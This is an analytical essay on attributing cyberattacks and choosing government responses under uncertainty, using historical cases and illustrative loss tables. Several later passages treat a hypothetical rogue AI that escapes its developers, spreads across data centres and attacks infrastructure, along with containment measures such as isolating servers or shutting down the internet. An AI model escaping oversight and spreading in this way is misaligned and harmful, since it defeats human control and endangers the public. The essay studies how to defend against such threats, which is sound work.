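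John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the Solar Sunrise intrusion the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. On 18 February 1998, FBI headquarters told all field offices that the "scale and timing" of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department (*Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion*, 1998). Vatis, then head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told the Senate that the timing and the links to internet providers in the Gulf had led many people to believe Iraq was responsible (*NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment*, 1999).

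Meanwhile, Harvard gave investigators system records on 13 February, and the owner of another computer that the intruders had used agreed to stop deleting old log entries. A court authorised a wiretap on the data. On 25 February, 22 days after the Air Force's report, agents searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. According to a memo that the FBI (1998) sent to the Attorney General in March, both confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about a third person in Israel. He was an older teenager, known as "The Analyzer", who had been guiding them. Vatis later put the total at more than 500 military, civilian government and private systems.

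The suspicion of Iraq was serious but rested largely on a coincidence, and the documents don't show that the government ever concluded Iraq was responsible. The FBI's message to its field offices did not name the country. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) relayed a newspaper report in which officials said they had no evidence that the intruders were targeting the Gulf deployments.

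The approach of war gave Iraq a stronger motive, which was a fair reason to raise the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence in question is considered. The mistake is to count the approach of war again as "suspicious timing". Suppose, for illustration, that in a normal month Iraq would have a 5 percent chance of being behind such an intrusion, or odds of 1 to 19. If the build-up multiplies the odds by 4, the probability rises to 17 percent. Counting the timing a second time raises it to 46 percent. If the Emirnet clue has a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability ends at 72 percent, when it should be 39 percent.

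Such coincidences were also more likely than they seemed. In February 1999, Hamre reported that the Defense Department was detecting 80 to 100 possible hacking events a day, so any crisis would have overlapped with some of them. Solar Sunrise was unusually large, but an attack of that size did not require a government, because the flaw had been circulating for about a year and anyone who knew how to use it could get into many systems. The Emirnet link also deserved less weight, since the intrusions had touched Harvard and Notre Dame as well, and nobody treated those links as evidence of who was responsible. Emirnet stood out because officials were already thinking about Iraq.

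A similar mistake followed in 2016, when Australia's first online census crashed and officials and the public speculated about a foreign state. Egan and Nie recount that months of investigation found an amateur attack on a badly prepared system. Automated attribution could make this error systematic. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes an AI attribution system that picks its answer from a set of known threat actors, so it cannot name two unknown teenagers or an escaped AI agent.

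### False flags

Nobody in Solar Sunrise tried to frame Iraq, but in a false flag, the attacker plants evidence to make the attack look like someone else's. On 9 February 2018, a destructive program later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts soon found that it resembled tools used by Chinese groups and by Lazarus. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) concluded that these similarities did not identify the attacker and might have been planted to confuse researchers.

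Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how the security company's analysts exposed the forgery. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, the Rich header, in most programs they produce, listing the tools used to build the program. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program, which seemed to show that the same people had built both. The analysts noticed the match on 13 February but held off naming Lazarus because it seemed "too good to be true". The header described a program made with a 1990s version of the tools, but the code contained a startup routine that only the 2010 version produces, so somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found a variant, apparently built in a hurry just after the attack, in which the header looked genuine.

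A hypothetical example shows why they were right to hold back. Suppose a match like this would appear in half of real Lazarus attacks and, by chance, in 1 percent of other people's. Its likelihood ratio is then 50. But if one in ten of the other attackers would plant the match on purpose, it would appear in about 11 percent of their attacks, and the ratio would fall below 5. Better forensic work on the match can't raise the ratio above 10 as long as one in ten other attackers would fake it, even if every real Lazarus attack contained it.

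Clues are therefore more valuable the harder they are to fake. An attacker can easily copy code, change the language of a comment or borrow a server in a third country. Bank records, a hosting company's files and intercepted conversations are much harder to forge. But the most harmful attacks may leave the fewest traces of any kind. Brake noted in *Strategic Risks of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (2015) that destructive programs can run with little communication with whoever controls them, which gives investigators less to follow.

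Misleading clues can arise by accident. Two other components of Olympic Destroyer shared a lot of code with known malicious programs only because they all used Mimikatz, a freely available hacking tool. If an AI agent assembles its tools from public code, they could resemble a state group's tools without anyone intending to deceive.

Exposing the forgery largely cleared Lazarus but did not identify the forger. The October 2020 indictment of Russian officers over NotPetya, which came 32 months after the ceremony, also covers this attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment accuses the officers of designing the code to look like the work of Lazarus. No court has tested the charges, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion about the culprit with "high confidence",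 according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

### How long official attribution takes

Governments often reach a view well before they publish it, so announcement dates are a poor guide to when they knew. The Concord Monitor (2017) reported in mid-June that the NSA had issued an internal assessment of WannaCry the week before, but the White House did not publicly name North Korea until December. The dates below also cover the destructive attack on Sony Pictures, NotPetya, and the SolarWinds operation, in which spies hid malicious code in a software company's updates.

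| Attack | Came to light | Internal assessment | Public US attribution | Delay until public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | Date not published | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 days |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | NSA, early June 2017 | North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | CIA, reportedly November 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | 7½ months |
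| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | Date not published | Russia, 15 April 2021 | 4 months |

Public attribution was quickest in the Sony case. DW's *FBI formally accuses N. Korea of hacking Sony* (2014) reported that the FBI relied partly on tools and internet addresses that overlapped with earlier North Korean activity. The FBI said it could not share all of its evidence without exposing sources and methods, which is one reason public statements lag behind private judgements. In the SolarWinds case, US agencies called the operation "likely Russian in origin" after about three weeks and took until April to name the intelligence service. The delay would be longer if counted from the first intrusion, because the spies had been inside the networks for months before anyone noticed.

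These four cases probably make attribution look easier than it is. The table can include only attacks that a government eventually attributed, so it leaves out cases such as Conficker, a self-spreading program that infected millions of computers and disrupted military communications in several European countries. Its creator was still unknown when Brake was writing. In all four cases, the culprit was also a state that investigators had been watching for years, and they would have no such history to draw on for an AI acting alone. Brake warned that after a major attack, the public could demand a response before investigators had time to make a credible attribution. Even the 25 days that attribution took in the Sony case would be a long wait for a government facing casualties.

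### Confidence and probability

The NSA linked WannaCry to North Korea with "moderate confidence". Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic. It is not a probability, so entering "moderate confidence" in a table as 60 percent would be a mistake. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for American analysts, has separate terms for probability, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

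Readers confuse likelihood with confidence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) argue that the two are distinct but hard to separate, because the same factors determine both. In their example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that she has low confidence in this judgement. They call this nonsensical, since weak evidence can't justify near-certainty.

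In the official definitions for cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means that investigators hold a party responsible beyond a reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to somebody but has significant gaps. The definitions of high and moderate confidence are at least partly about how likely the party is to be guilty, so a cabinet that hears "high confidence" after a cyberattack may be getting a probability, a grade for the evidence, or a mixture of the two.

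The government needs the probability, preferably as a range, to calculate expected losses. Suppose two teams both put the chance of a state-directed attack at 65 percent, one from many independent sources and the other from a single intercepted message. If the well-sourced team's range is 60 to 70 percent, containment has the lowest expected loss across the whole range, using the original illustrative losses. If the other team's range is 40 to 90 percent, containment is best over most of it, but at 90 percent retaliation has an expected loss of 28, against 39.5 for containment. The cabinet could not tell from the word "moderate" which of these positions it is in. Researchers at the National Intelligence University observe that analysts seem to use the word by default for most of what they write.

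## What makes a response acceptable under every hypothesis

A cabinet told that the probability is "between 40 and 90 percent", or given no number at all, cannot simply pick the action with the lowest expected loss, because the choice depends on where in the range the probability lies. RAND's players looked for "no-regret" responses instead. These are better called robust responses, meaning that their results are acceptable under every hypothesis taken seriously, even if they are best under none. Decision theorists have defined "acceptable" in several ways, which don't always agree.

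The illustrative two-column table is small enough to test these answers by hand. Its losses, with the state-directed attack first, are 20 and 100 for retaliating, 80 and 10 for cooperating, 40 and 35 for containing, and 90 and 95 for doing nothing.

### Dominance and threshold probabilities

One action dominates another if its loss is no higher under any hypothesis and lower under at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that a choice should respect dominance, and the hard part is choosing among the actions that remain. Containment dominates doing nothing because its loss is lower under both hypotheses (40 against 90, and 35 against 95). A government can therefore rule out doing nothing without knowing anything about who attacked. Dominance can't rule out any of the other three actions, because in any pair of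 them, each has a lower loss than the other under one hypothesis.

If analysts can supply a probability, expected loss settles the rest. With p as the probability of a state-directed attack, the expected losses are:

- retaliate: 100 − 80p
- cooperate: 10 + 70p
- contain: 35 + 5p

Cooperation and containment are equally good when 10 + 70p = 35 + 5p, which gives p = 25/65, or about 38 percent. Containment and retaliation are equally good when p = 65/85, or about 76 percent. The best action changes at these threshold probabilities. Below 38 percent the government should cooperate, between 38 and 76 percent it should contain, and above 76 percent it should retaliate.

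The thresholds make the analysts' job easier, because the cabinet only needs to know which of three bands the probability is in. Analysts don't have to settle whether it is 45 or 70 percent, because the choice is the same for both. A report that a state-directed attack is "likely" would not quite settle the choice, because the official range for that word, 55 to 80 percent, extends into the band for retaliation. Choosing the wrong response adds little to the expected loss when the probability is near a threshold, and more when it is further away. If a government retaliates because it believes the probability is 80 percent when the evidence supports only 60, its expected loss is 52, compared with 38 for containment.

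### Smallest worst loss and smallest worst regret

A government can compare worst cases without assigning any probabilities. The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Containment is easily the best choice under this rule, with a worst loss of 40. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald adapted the idea from game theory, treating nature as an opponent who answers any action with the worst possible state of the world. This assumption is odd for an attack that has already happened, because the government's response cannot change who carried it out.

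Leonard Savage proposed comparing actions by their regret, which is how much worse an action does than the best available action under the same hypothesis. If a state directed the attack, the best action is retaliation, with a loss of 20. Containment has a loss of 40, so its regret is 40 − 20 = 20. If an undirected AI carried out the attack, the best action is cooperation, with a loss of 10. Containment then has a loss of 35, so its regret is 35 − 10 = 25. Savage's rule, called minimax regret, is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

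| Action | Worst loss | Regret if state-directed | Regret if undirected AI | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Contain | 40 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Do nothing | 95 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

The economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret for public policy when nobody can credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that an action with a small worst regret is close to the best available whatever the truth is. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the same rule to climate policy. It ranks policies by their worst regret across scenarios, using 100 model structures from the published literature.

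Both rules ignore how improbable the worst case is. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that a state directed the attack. Retaliation then has a lower expected loss than containment (24 against 39.75), but both rules still favour containment. Evidence can change the result only if it rules out a hypothesis altogether. Manski would reply to this objection that he recommends minimax regret only where credible probabilities are missing. That is a fair answer for the first hours after an attack, but it gets weaker as evidence comes in.

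Wald's rule has another weakness when one hypothesis is hopeless. Suppose the government adds a column for an AI so widespread that hardly anything helps, with illustrative losses of 112 for retaliating, 110 for cooperating, 111 for containing and 115 for doing nothing. Every action's worst loss is now in that column, so Wald's rule switches from containment to cooperation over a difference of one point, however unlikely the hypothesis. The regrets in the new column are only 2, 0, 1 and 5, and minimax regret still picks containment. Puppe and Schlag (2006) re-examined the axioms John Milnor used in 1954 to justify Wald's rule, and found that a decision-maker can ignore a hypothesis without violating them if every outcome under it is worse than every outcome under the others. This weakness matters here because many of RAND's players feared that nothing would work against a widespread AI, and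 it is a good reason to prefer minimax regret to Wald's rule.

### When an option nobody chooses changes the choice

Regret also has a problem, because a response's regret depends on which other responses are being considered. Suppose officials propose containing the damage and sanctioning the suspected state. The illustrative loss is 25 if the state is guilty, because the sanctions punish it, and 48 if it is innocent, because they alienate a country whose help the government needs. Then somebody adds a disabling strike, which would destroy the state's ability to attack again. Its loss is 0 if the state is guilty and 120 if it is innocent.

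| Action | Loss if state-directed | Loss if undirected AI | Worst regret without the strike | Worst regret with the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 20 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 80 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Contain | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Contain plus sanctions | 25 | 48 | 38 | 38 |
| Disabling strike | 0 | 120 | not listed | 110 |

Without the strike as an option, containment has the smallest worst-case regret, at 25. Adding the strike lowers the best achievable loss against a guilty state from 20 to 0, which raises containment's regret under that hypothesis from 20 to 40. Containment plus sanctions then has the smallest worst-case regret, at 38. A government following this rule would never order the strike, which has by far the largest worst-case regret, but having it as an option leads the government to add sanctions to containment.

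The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and thought it very serious. He argued that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski quotes him in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) but disagrees. He points out that when several actions tie for the smallest worst regret, there is generally one among them that no other action dominates, and he concludes that dependence on the list is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a weaker condition, under which an extra option can change the choice among the existing ones only if it is strictly the best under some hypothesis. The strike is such an option, and a defender of regret could say it is relevant because it shows how much better the government could do against a guilty state.

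That defence may hold for an individual who really has all the options, but it is less reassuring for a cabinet, whose options come from its staff.

An adviser who wants sanctions could get them by proposing a strike that nobody would order. To guard against this, the list of options should include only actions the government would be prepared to take.

Comparing responses two at a time does not solve the problem. If the only options are containment alone and containment plus sanctions, the second wins because its worst regret is 13, against 15 for the first, but it loses in the longer list that leaves out the strike. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that with three or more hypotheses, such comparisons can even form a cycle. Suppose response A has losses of 0, 10 and 20 under three hypotheses, B has 10, 20 and 0, and C has 20, 0 and 10. B beats A, C beats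 B, and A beats C when each pair is judged by worst regret.

### A fixed limit on losses

A government can avoid this dependence by deciding in advance how large a loss it could accept. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this approach robust satisficing. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. With an illustrative limit of 45, containment is the only acceptable response in the original table. Retaliation fails if the attacker is an undirected AI, and cooperation fails if it is a state. Adding the disabling strike as an option doesn't change this result, and containment plus sanctions narrowly fails, with a loss of 48.

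Around the turn of the millennium, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a related method, Robust Decision Making, which uses computer simulations to test policies against many possible futures. One early study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when even experts are sure to be surprised.

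Lempert and colleagues usually define a good enough result as one with small regret, so whether a response passes again depends on which options are listed. With a regret limit of 30, containment passes in the original table but fails once the strike is available, although its own results haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, therefore prefer a fixed limit on the outcome itself. They add that a catastrophe nothing could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though its regret is zero. The case for regret is that leaders want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, which seems right for a government trying to prevent mass casualties.

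The level of a fixed limit needs to be justified. In the original table, containment is the only acceptable response at any limit from 40 up to just below 80, so the choice of 45 hardly matters. Below 40, no response is acceptable under both hypotheses, and the government needs another way to choose. It might pick the response that passes under the most hypotheses, but splitting one hypothesis in two would change the count. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that such counting implicitly relies on probabilities. Requiring a response to pass under every hypothesis avoids the counting, but somebody still has to decide which hypotheses are likely enough to include.

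### When the probability is a range

Some decision rules use a range of probabilities, rather than a single probability or none at all. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. No single probability explains this preference. If someone avoids betting on red from the unknown urn because she thinks red has less than an even chance, she should be eager to bet on black from that urn.

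In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. In terms of losses, she finds each action's highest expected loss across the set and picks the action for which this is lowest. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. Under one of these axioms, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two gambles considers a mixture of them at least as good as either, because mixing hedges her bets.

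Suppose analysts put the probability of a state-directed attack between 30 and 80 percent.

| Action | Expected loss at 30 percent | Expected loss at 80 percent | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 76 | 36 | 76 |
| Cooperate with the suspected state | 31 | 66 | 66 |
| Contain | 36.5 | 39 | 39 |

Containment has the lowest worst expected loss. This rule is the same as Wald's if the range runs from 0 to 100 percent, and the same as ordinary expected loss if the range shrinks to a single figure. It therefore largely answers the complaint that worst-case rules ignore evidence. When the evidence narrows the range to 85 to 95 percent, the worst expected loss is 32 for retaliation and 39.75 for containment, so the government retaliates.

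The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test. An action is E-admissible if it has the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range (Levi 1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). With a range of 30 to 80 percent, cooperation passes because it is best at 30 percent, containment because it is best in the middle, and retaliation because it is best at 80 percent. The test therefore rules out none of the cabinet's three actions. Levi allows a second criterion for choosing among them, such as the lowest maximum expected loss, which would again select containment.

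Mogensen and Thorstad object that Levi's test gives individual probabilities too much influence, since retaliation passes only because of the last few points of the range. They object similarly to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which uses only the least favourable probability for each action. Whoever sets the ends of the range therefore has a lot of influence over the decision.

Levi's test excludes some actions that cautious rules would choose. Suppose containment works less well than expected and has losses of 55 and 50. It still has the smallest worst loss and the smallest worst regret, and its worst expected loss over the range is 54, far below cooperation's 66. But it is no longer the best action at any probability, so Levi's test excludes it. It comes closest at 60 percent, where its expected loss is 53 and retaliation and cooperation both have 52. In *Extensions of Expected Utility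 Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a safe option has the best worst expectation but is never the best choice for any probability in the range. They also show that neither Levi's test nor choosing by worst expectation exposes its user to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, so this common test of rationality can't decide between them.

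Levi would reject this weaker version of containment, and a mathematical argument seems to support him. A government could do better on average under both hypotheses by retaliating with a probability of 43 percent and otherwise cooperating, which would give expected losses of 54.2 and 48.7. But no cabinet would leave a possible war to chance, and Levi himself thinks that few decisions allow every such mixture. If choosing at random is ruled out, a government could reasonably accept slightly higher expected losses to avoid the two disasters in the table.

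Another approach, Starr's domain criterion, is to choose the action that is best over the largest share of the probability range. It was a forerunner of RAND's method. Between 30 and 80 percent, containment is best over about three quarters of the range. Over the full range from 0 to 100 percent, cooperation narrowly wins, with 38.5 percent of the range against 38.0 for containment and 23.5 for retaliation. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this criterion to an election in which each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. If the government listed two nearly identical versions of containment, each might be best over only 19 percent of the range and fall behind even retaliation. They prefer the equivalent of approval voting, which counts all the probabilities at which an action's expected loss is acceptable. With a limit of 45, containment is acceptable at every probability,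 cooperation only up to 50 percent, and retaliation only from about 69 percent.

### Does a government always have a probability?

Strict Bayesians think these methods are unnecessary because a rational decision maker always has a single probability, even if she can't say exactly what it is. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, advises policymakers to make their best estimates and stick with expected value. This view has some merit, because choices imply probabilities. A government that chooses containment in the original table acts as if the probability were between 38 and 76 percent. If it also signs an agreement with the suspected state that would make sense only below 20 percent, a strict Bayesian would call the two decisions inconsistent.

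Savage gave a reason to think that a range of probabilities reduces to a single number. If analysts consider every probability from 30 to 80 percent equally likely to be correct, the average is 55 percent, and each action has the same expected loss as it would if they had estimated 55 percent.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that none of the figures in the range need be correct. The philosopher James Joyce holds that when evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person should have an equally incomplete opinion. There is then no correct figure to be uncertain about, and nothing to average. The philosopher Chandler reports the argument that a set of probabilities represents suspended judgement better than a single number does. But Mogensen and Thorstad point out that practitioners often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists.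 Savage's argument would then apply.

The dispute can decide whether a country goes to war. Suppose the probability range is 70 to 90 percent. A strict Bayesian who settles on the midpoint, 80 percent, retaliates, because retaliation has an expected loss of 36 and containment has one of 39. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the government contains, because the expected loss from retaliation is 44 at the bottom of the range, while the loss from containment never exceeds 39.5. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative for every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if it has the better worst case. With a range of 40 to 60 percent, containment is objectively rational against every rival. With a range of 70 to 90 percent, neither containment nor retaliation is, and a minister who favours either should expect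 informed colleagues to disagree.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, a method for finding how wrong a best guess could be before an action's result became unacceptable. The analyst gradually widens the range of possibilities around the guess and notes when each action could first produce an unacceptable result. The most robust action is the one whose result stays acceptable over the widest range.

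With a limit of 45 on expected loss, containment passes this test for any guess, because its expected loss never exceeds 40. The method's weakness is that it can rate an option as more robust even when that option is acceptable over a smaller range of probabilities. Suppose the government's best guess is a 20 percent chance of a state-directed attack. Cooperation stays within the limit until the probability reaches 50 percent, so the guess can be off by 30 points. Containment plus sanctions exceeds the limit below 13 percent, so the guess can be off by only 7 points. Cooperation is therefore far more robust on this test, although it is acceptable over only half of all possible probabilities and containment plus sanctions is acceptable over 87 percent of them. If the evidence really supported a probability of 70 percent, cooperation would have an expected loss of 59 and containment plus sanctions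 about 32.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich makes this criticism in general terms in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*. He argues that info-gap's model of robustness is a simple case of Wald's rule and examines only the neighbourhood of the best guess. The range around that guess can in principle grow without limit, but the analyst stops widening it for each action at the first failure and never learns how the action performs beyond it. This is a reasonable way to check a good estimate, but in the first days after an attack, when the estimate may be little more than a suspicion, it could make a response look much safer than it is.

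### How much depends on containment

In the original table, containment has the smallest worst loss and the smallest worst regret, is the only response within the limit of 45, and has the lowest expected loss at even odds. A cabinet whose members disagree about how to handle uncertainty could therefore still agree on what to do. But these results are not independent, since every rule uses the same eight losses. The worst-loss and worst-regret rules were also likely to agree. Manski notes that they give the same choice when the best achievable result is the same under every hypothesis, and here the best achievable losses, 20 and 10, are close.

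The decision rules soon stop agreeing on containment if it works less well than the table assumes. If its losses are more than 5 points higher under both hypotheses, it exceeds the limit of 45. Above 7.5 points, cooperation has a lower expected loss at even odds, and above 14 points, containment is not the best action at any probability. Minimax regret would still favour containment until its losses rose by 35 points, and Wald's rule until they rose by 40. RAND's players doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown at all, so errors of this size are quite possible. A government that relies on these worst-case rules could therefore keep choosing containment well past the point where another action has a lower expected loss.

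## Which responses do not depend on who attacked

Containment is a single row in the original table, but it covers many separate measures, from replacing passwords to disconnecting data centres. Some are worth taking whoever attacked, while others are worth taking only if a particular hypothesis about the attacker is likely enough. RAND's players did not separate the two kinds, and their label, "no-regret", can mean three different things.

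### Three meanings of "no-regret"

In the strictest sense, a no-regret action is the best one under every hypothesis. The original table has no such action, because retaliation is best if a state directed the attack and cooperation is best if an undirected AI launched it.

The term can also mean an extra step worth taking whatever else the government does. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing stolen passwords and access keys causes 2 points of disruption and prevents 6 points of further damage under both hypotheses. The losses from retaliating, cooperating and containing then each fall by 4. The government should replace the passwords and keys, but this doesn't help it choose among the three actions, because the differences between their losses stay the same.

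Containment is "no-regret" only in the loosest sense, as a compromise that is tolerable under every hypothesis. Its regret is 20 under one hypothesis and 25 under the other, so another response would have been better whichever is true.

Confusing additions with compromises can lead a government to the wrong choice. Hardening is part of containment, but a government can also harden its systems and then cooperate with the suspected state. Suppose hardening lowers the loss from cooperating with a guilty state from 80 to 60, because the state can do less with what it learns, and leaves the loss at 10 if the attacker is an undirected AI. At even odds, cooperation with hardening then has an expected loss of 35, compared with 37.5 for containment. A cabinet that treated hardening as an alternative to cooperation would miss the better option.

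Many measures help more under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose isolating a suspect data centre causes 8 points of damage by interrupting services. It prevents 20 points of damage if an AI is spreading from there, but only 3 if a state is responsible, because the state can attack from somewhere else. Isolation then reduces total damage by 12 points in the first case and increases it by 5 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of an undirected AI attack is above 5/17, or about 29 percent. The government still has to judge who attacked, but only well enough to tell whether that probability is above 29 percent.

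### Testing the candidates

A government can ask whether each measure helps under every hypothesis about the attacker, what harm or expense it would cause if it proved unnecessary, whether it is reversible, and whether it rules out an action the government may want later. The last question matters because evidence about the attacker will keep arriving. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends AI policies that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible.

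The table applies the questions to RAND's three suggestions and five other measures, ordered roughly from least to most dependent on the attacker's identity.

| Response | Does it help under both hypotheses? | Cost if unnecessary | Can it be undone? | Does it rule out a later action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace stolen credentials | Yes | Locked-out users, broken connections | No need | No |
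| Harden critical systems | Yes, if done in time | Staff time, some downtime | Mostly | No |
| Plan how to neutralise robots and vehicles | Yes | Staff time | Yes, until someone carries it out | No |
| Ask AI developers to check their logs | Mainly if the AI ran on a developer's machines | A few hours' work | No need | No |
| Query the suspected state privately | Yes, though the answer proves little | Reveals some of what the victim knows | No | Not if it stays private |
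| Isolate suspect data centres | More against a spreading AI | Lost services | Usually | It may destroy evidence |
| Put forces on alert | Mainly against states | May alarm an innocent state | Only in part | It may rule out cooperation |
| Shut down networks widely | Slows a spreading AI, but may finish a saboteur's work | Very large | Slowly, and not the harm | It hampers almost everything else |

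Replacing credentials works equally well against spies, criminals and AI agents, because each loses its access. Hugging Face replaced its credentials before it knew who had attacked. This fails if the intruder is still in the system and can read the new keys, so the victim has to remove the intruder first.

Hardening critical systems also helps against any attacker, but it is slow. Organisations typically take about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and a hospital can't switch off its medical systems to speed up the work. In the first week, hardening would mostly consist of emergency measures such as closing outside connections.

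It is easy to plan to neutralise dangerous machines but hard to do it. Smith and colleagues report that the players did not know which machines were most at risk, and would have needed help from manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the attacker had already compromised them. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, since that could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

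Asking AI developers to check their logs is worthwhile even if an escaped model seems unlikely. If asking has a downside of half a point and finding an escaped model early has a benefit of 10 points, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an escape is above 5 percent.

Ordering developers to switch their models off is a much bigger step. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. During an attack, such an order could take away tools that defenders were using to analyse it.

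A private query to the suspected state can prompt it to check its own systems and opens a channel that both sides may need later. In all four runs, players wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. Even an honest denial would prove little. A guilty state would learn from the query how far the victim has traced the attack, so the message should leave out technical details.

Isolating a data centre cuts off its legitimate users as well as the attacker. Where the systems control physical equipment, a mistake can do harm almost at once. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) note in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* that even seconds of disruption to energy control networks can cause outages and safety hazards. If the government disconnects the data centre's machines from the network but leaves them running, investigators can still examine their memory, which switching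 them off would erase.

### How an alert looks to a rival

RAND's players worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. That risk exists whoever made the original attack, but a military alert may not be a sensible precaution in every case, because it can look much the same whether a country is protecting itself or preparing to strike. Dispersing aircraft and sending ships to sea, for example, makes forces both harder to destroy and readier to attack.

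Suppose the suspected state is innocent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the victim will attack it. It expects to see such movements 90 percent of the time if the victim is preparing an attack, and 30 percent of the time if the victim is only taking precautions. These illustrative figures give a likelihood ratio of 3, so seeing the movements raises the odds of an attack from 1:9 to 1:3, and the probability from 10 to 25 percent. If the innocent state then puts its own forces on alert, the victim will make the same calculation about a country it already suspects.

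An AI attack that no one directed could make the misunderstanding worse. In RAND's scenario, the attacks were happening around the world, so if China was not behind them, it might have been losing control of its own systems just as American forces mobilised. It could reasonably have taken the two together as the start of a war.

A government can reduce the danger by protecting its forces without moving them closer to the rival, for example by guarding bases and switching to backup communications. It can also tell the rival privately what it is doing and why. But the rival may not believe the explanation, and it may stay on alert after the government has stood its own forces down.

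### What a wide shutdown would cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three extreme measures the United States might take: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, or releasing programs to fight the AI. Vermeer chose these because they could reach the whole world and the country might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He assumed that the government already knew it was facing a catastrophic rogue AI. A government that still suspects a state attacker has less reason to accept the damage these measures would cause.

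People depend on the internet for finance, public safety, traffic control, military functions and the control of industrial equipment. Vermeer expects an unprepared shutdown to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being, but does not quantify either. If a state attacked to disrupt the country, a shutdown would cause much of the disruption the attacker wanted.

It is also doubtful that a shutdown would succeed. One method is to have the largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Another method targets the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would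 probably fail after a day, once stored copies had expired, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Cutting physical connections would be harder still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. All three methods would at best confine the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected machines and coordinate that work without the internet.

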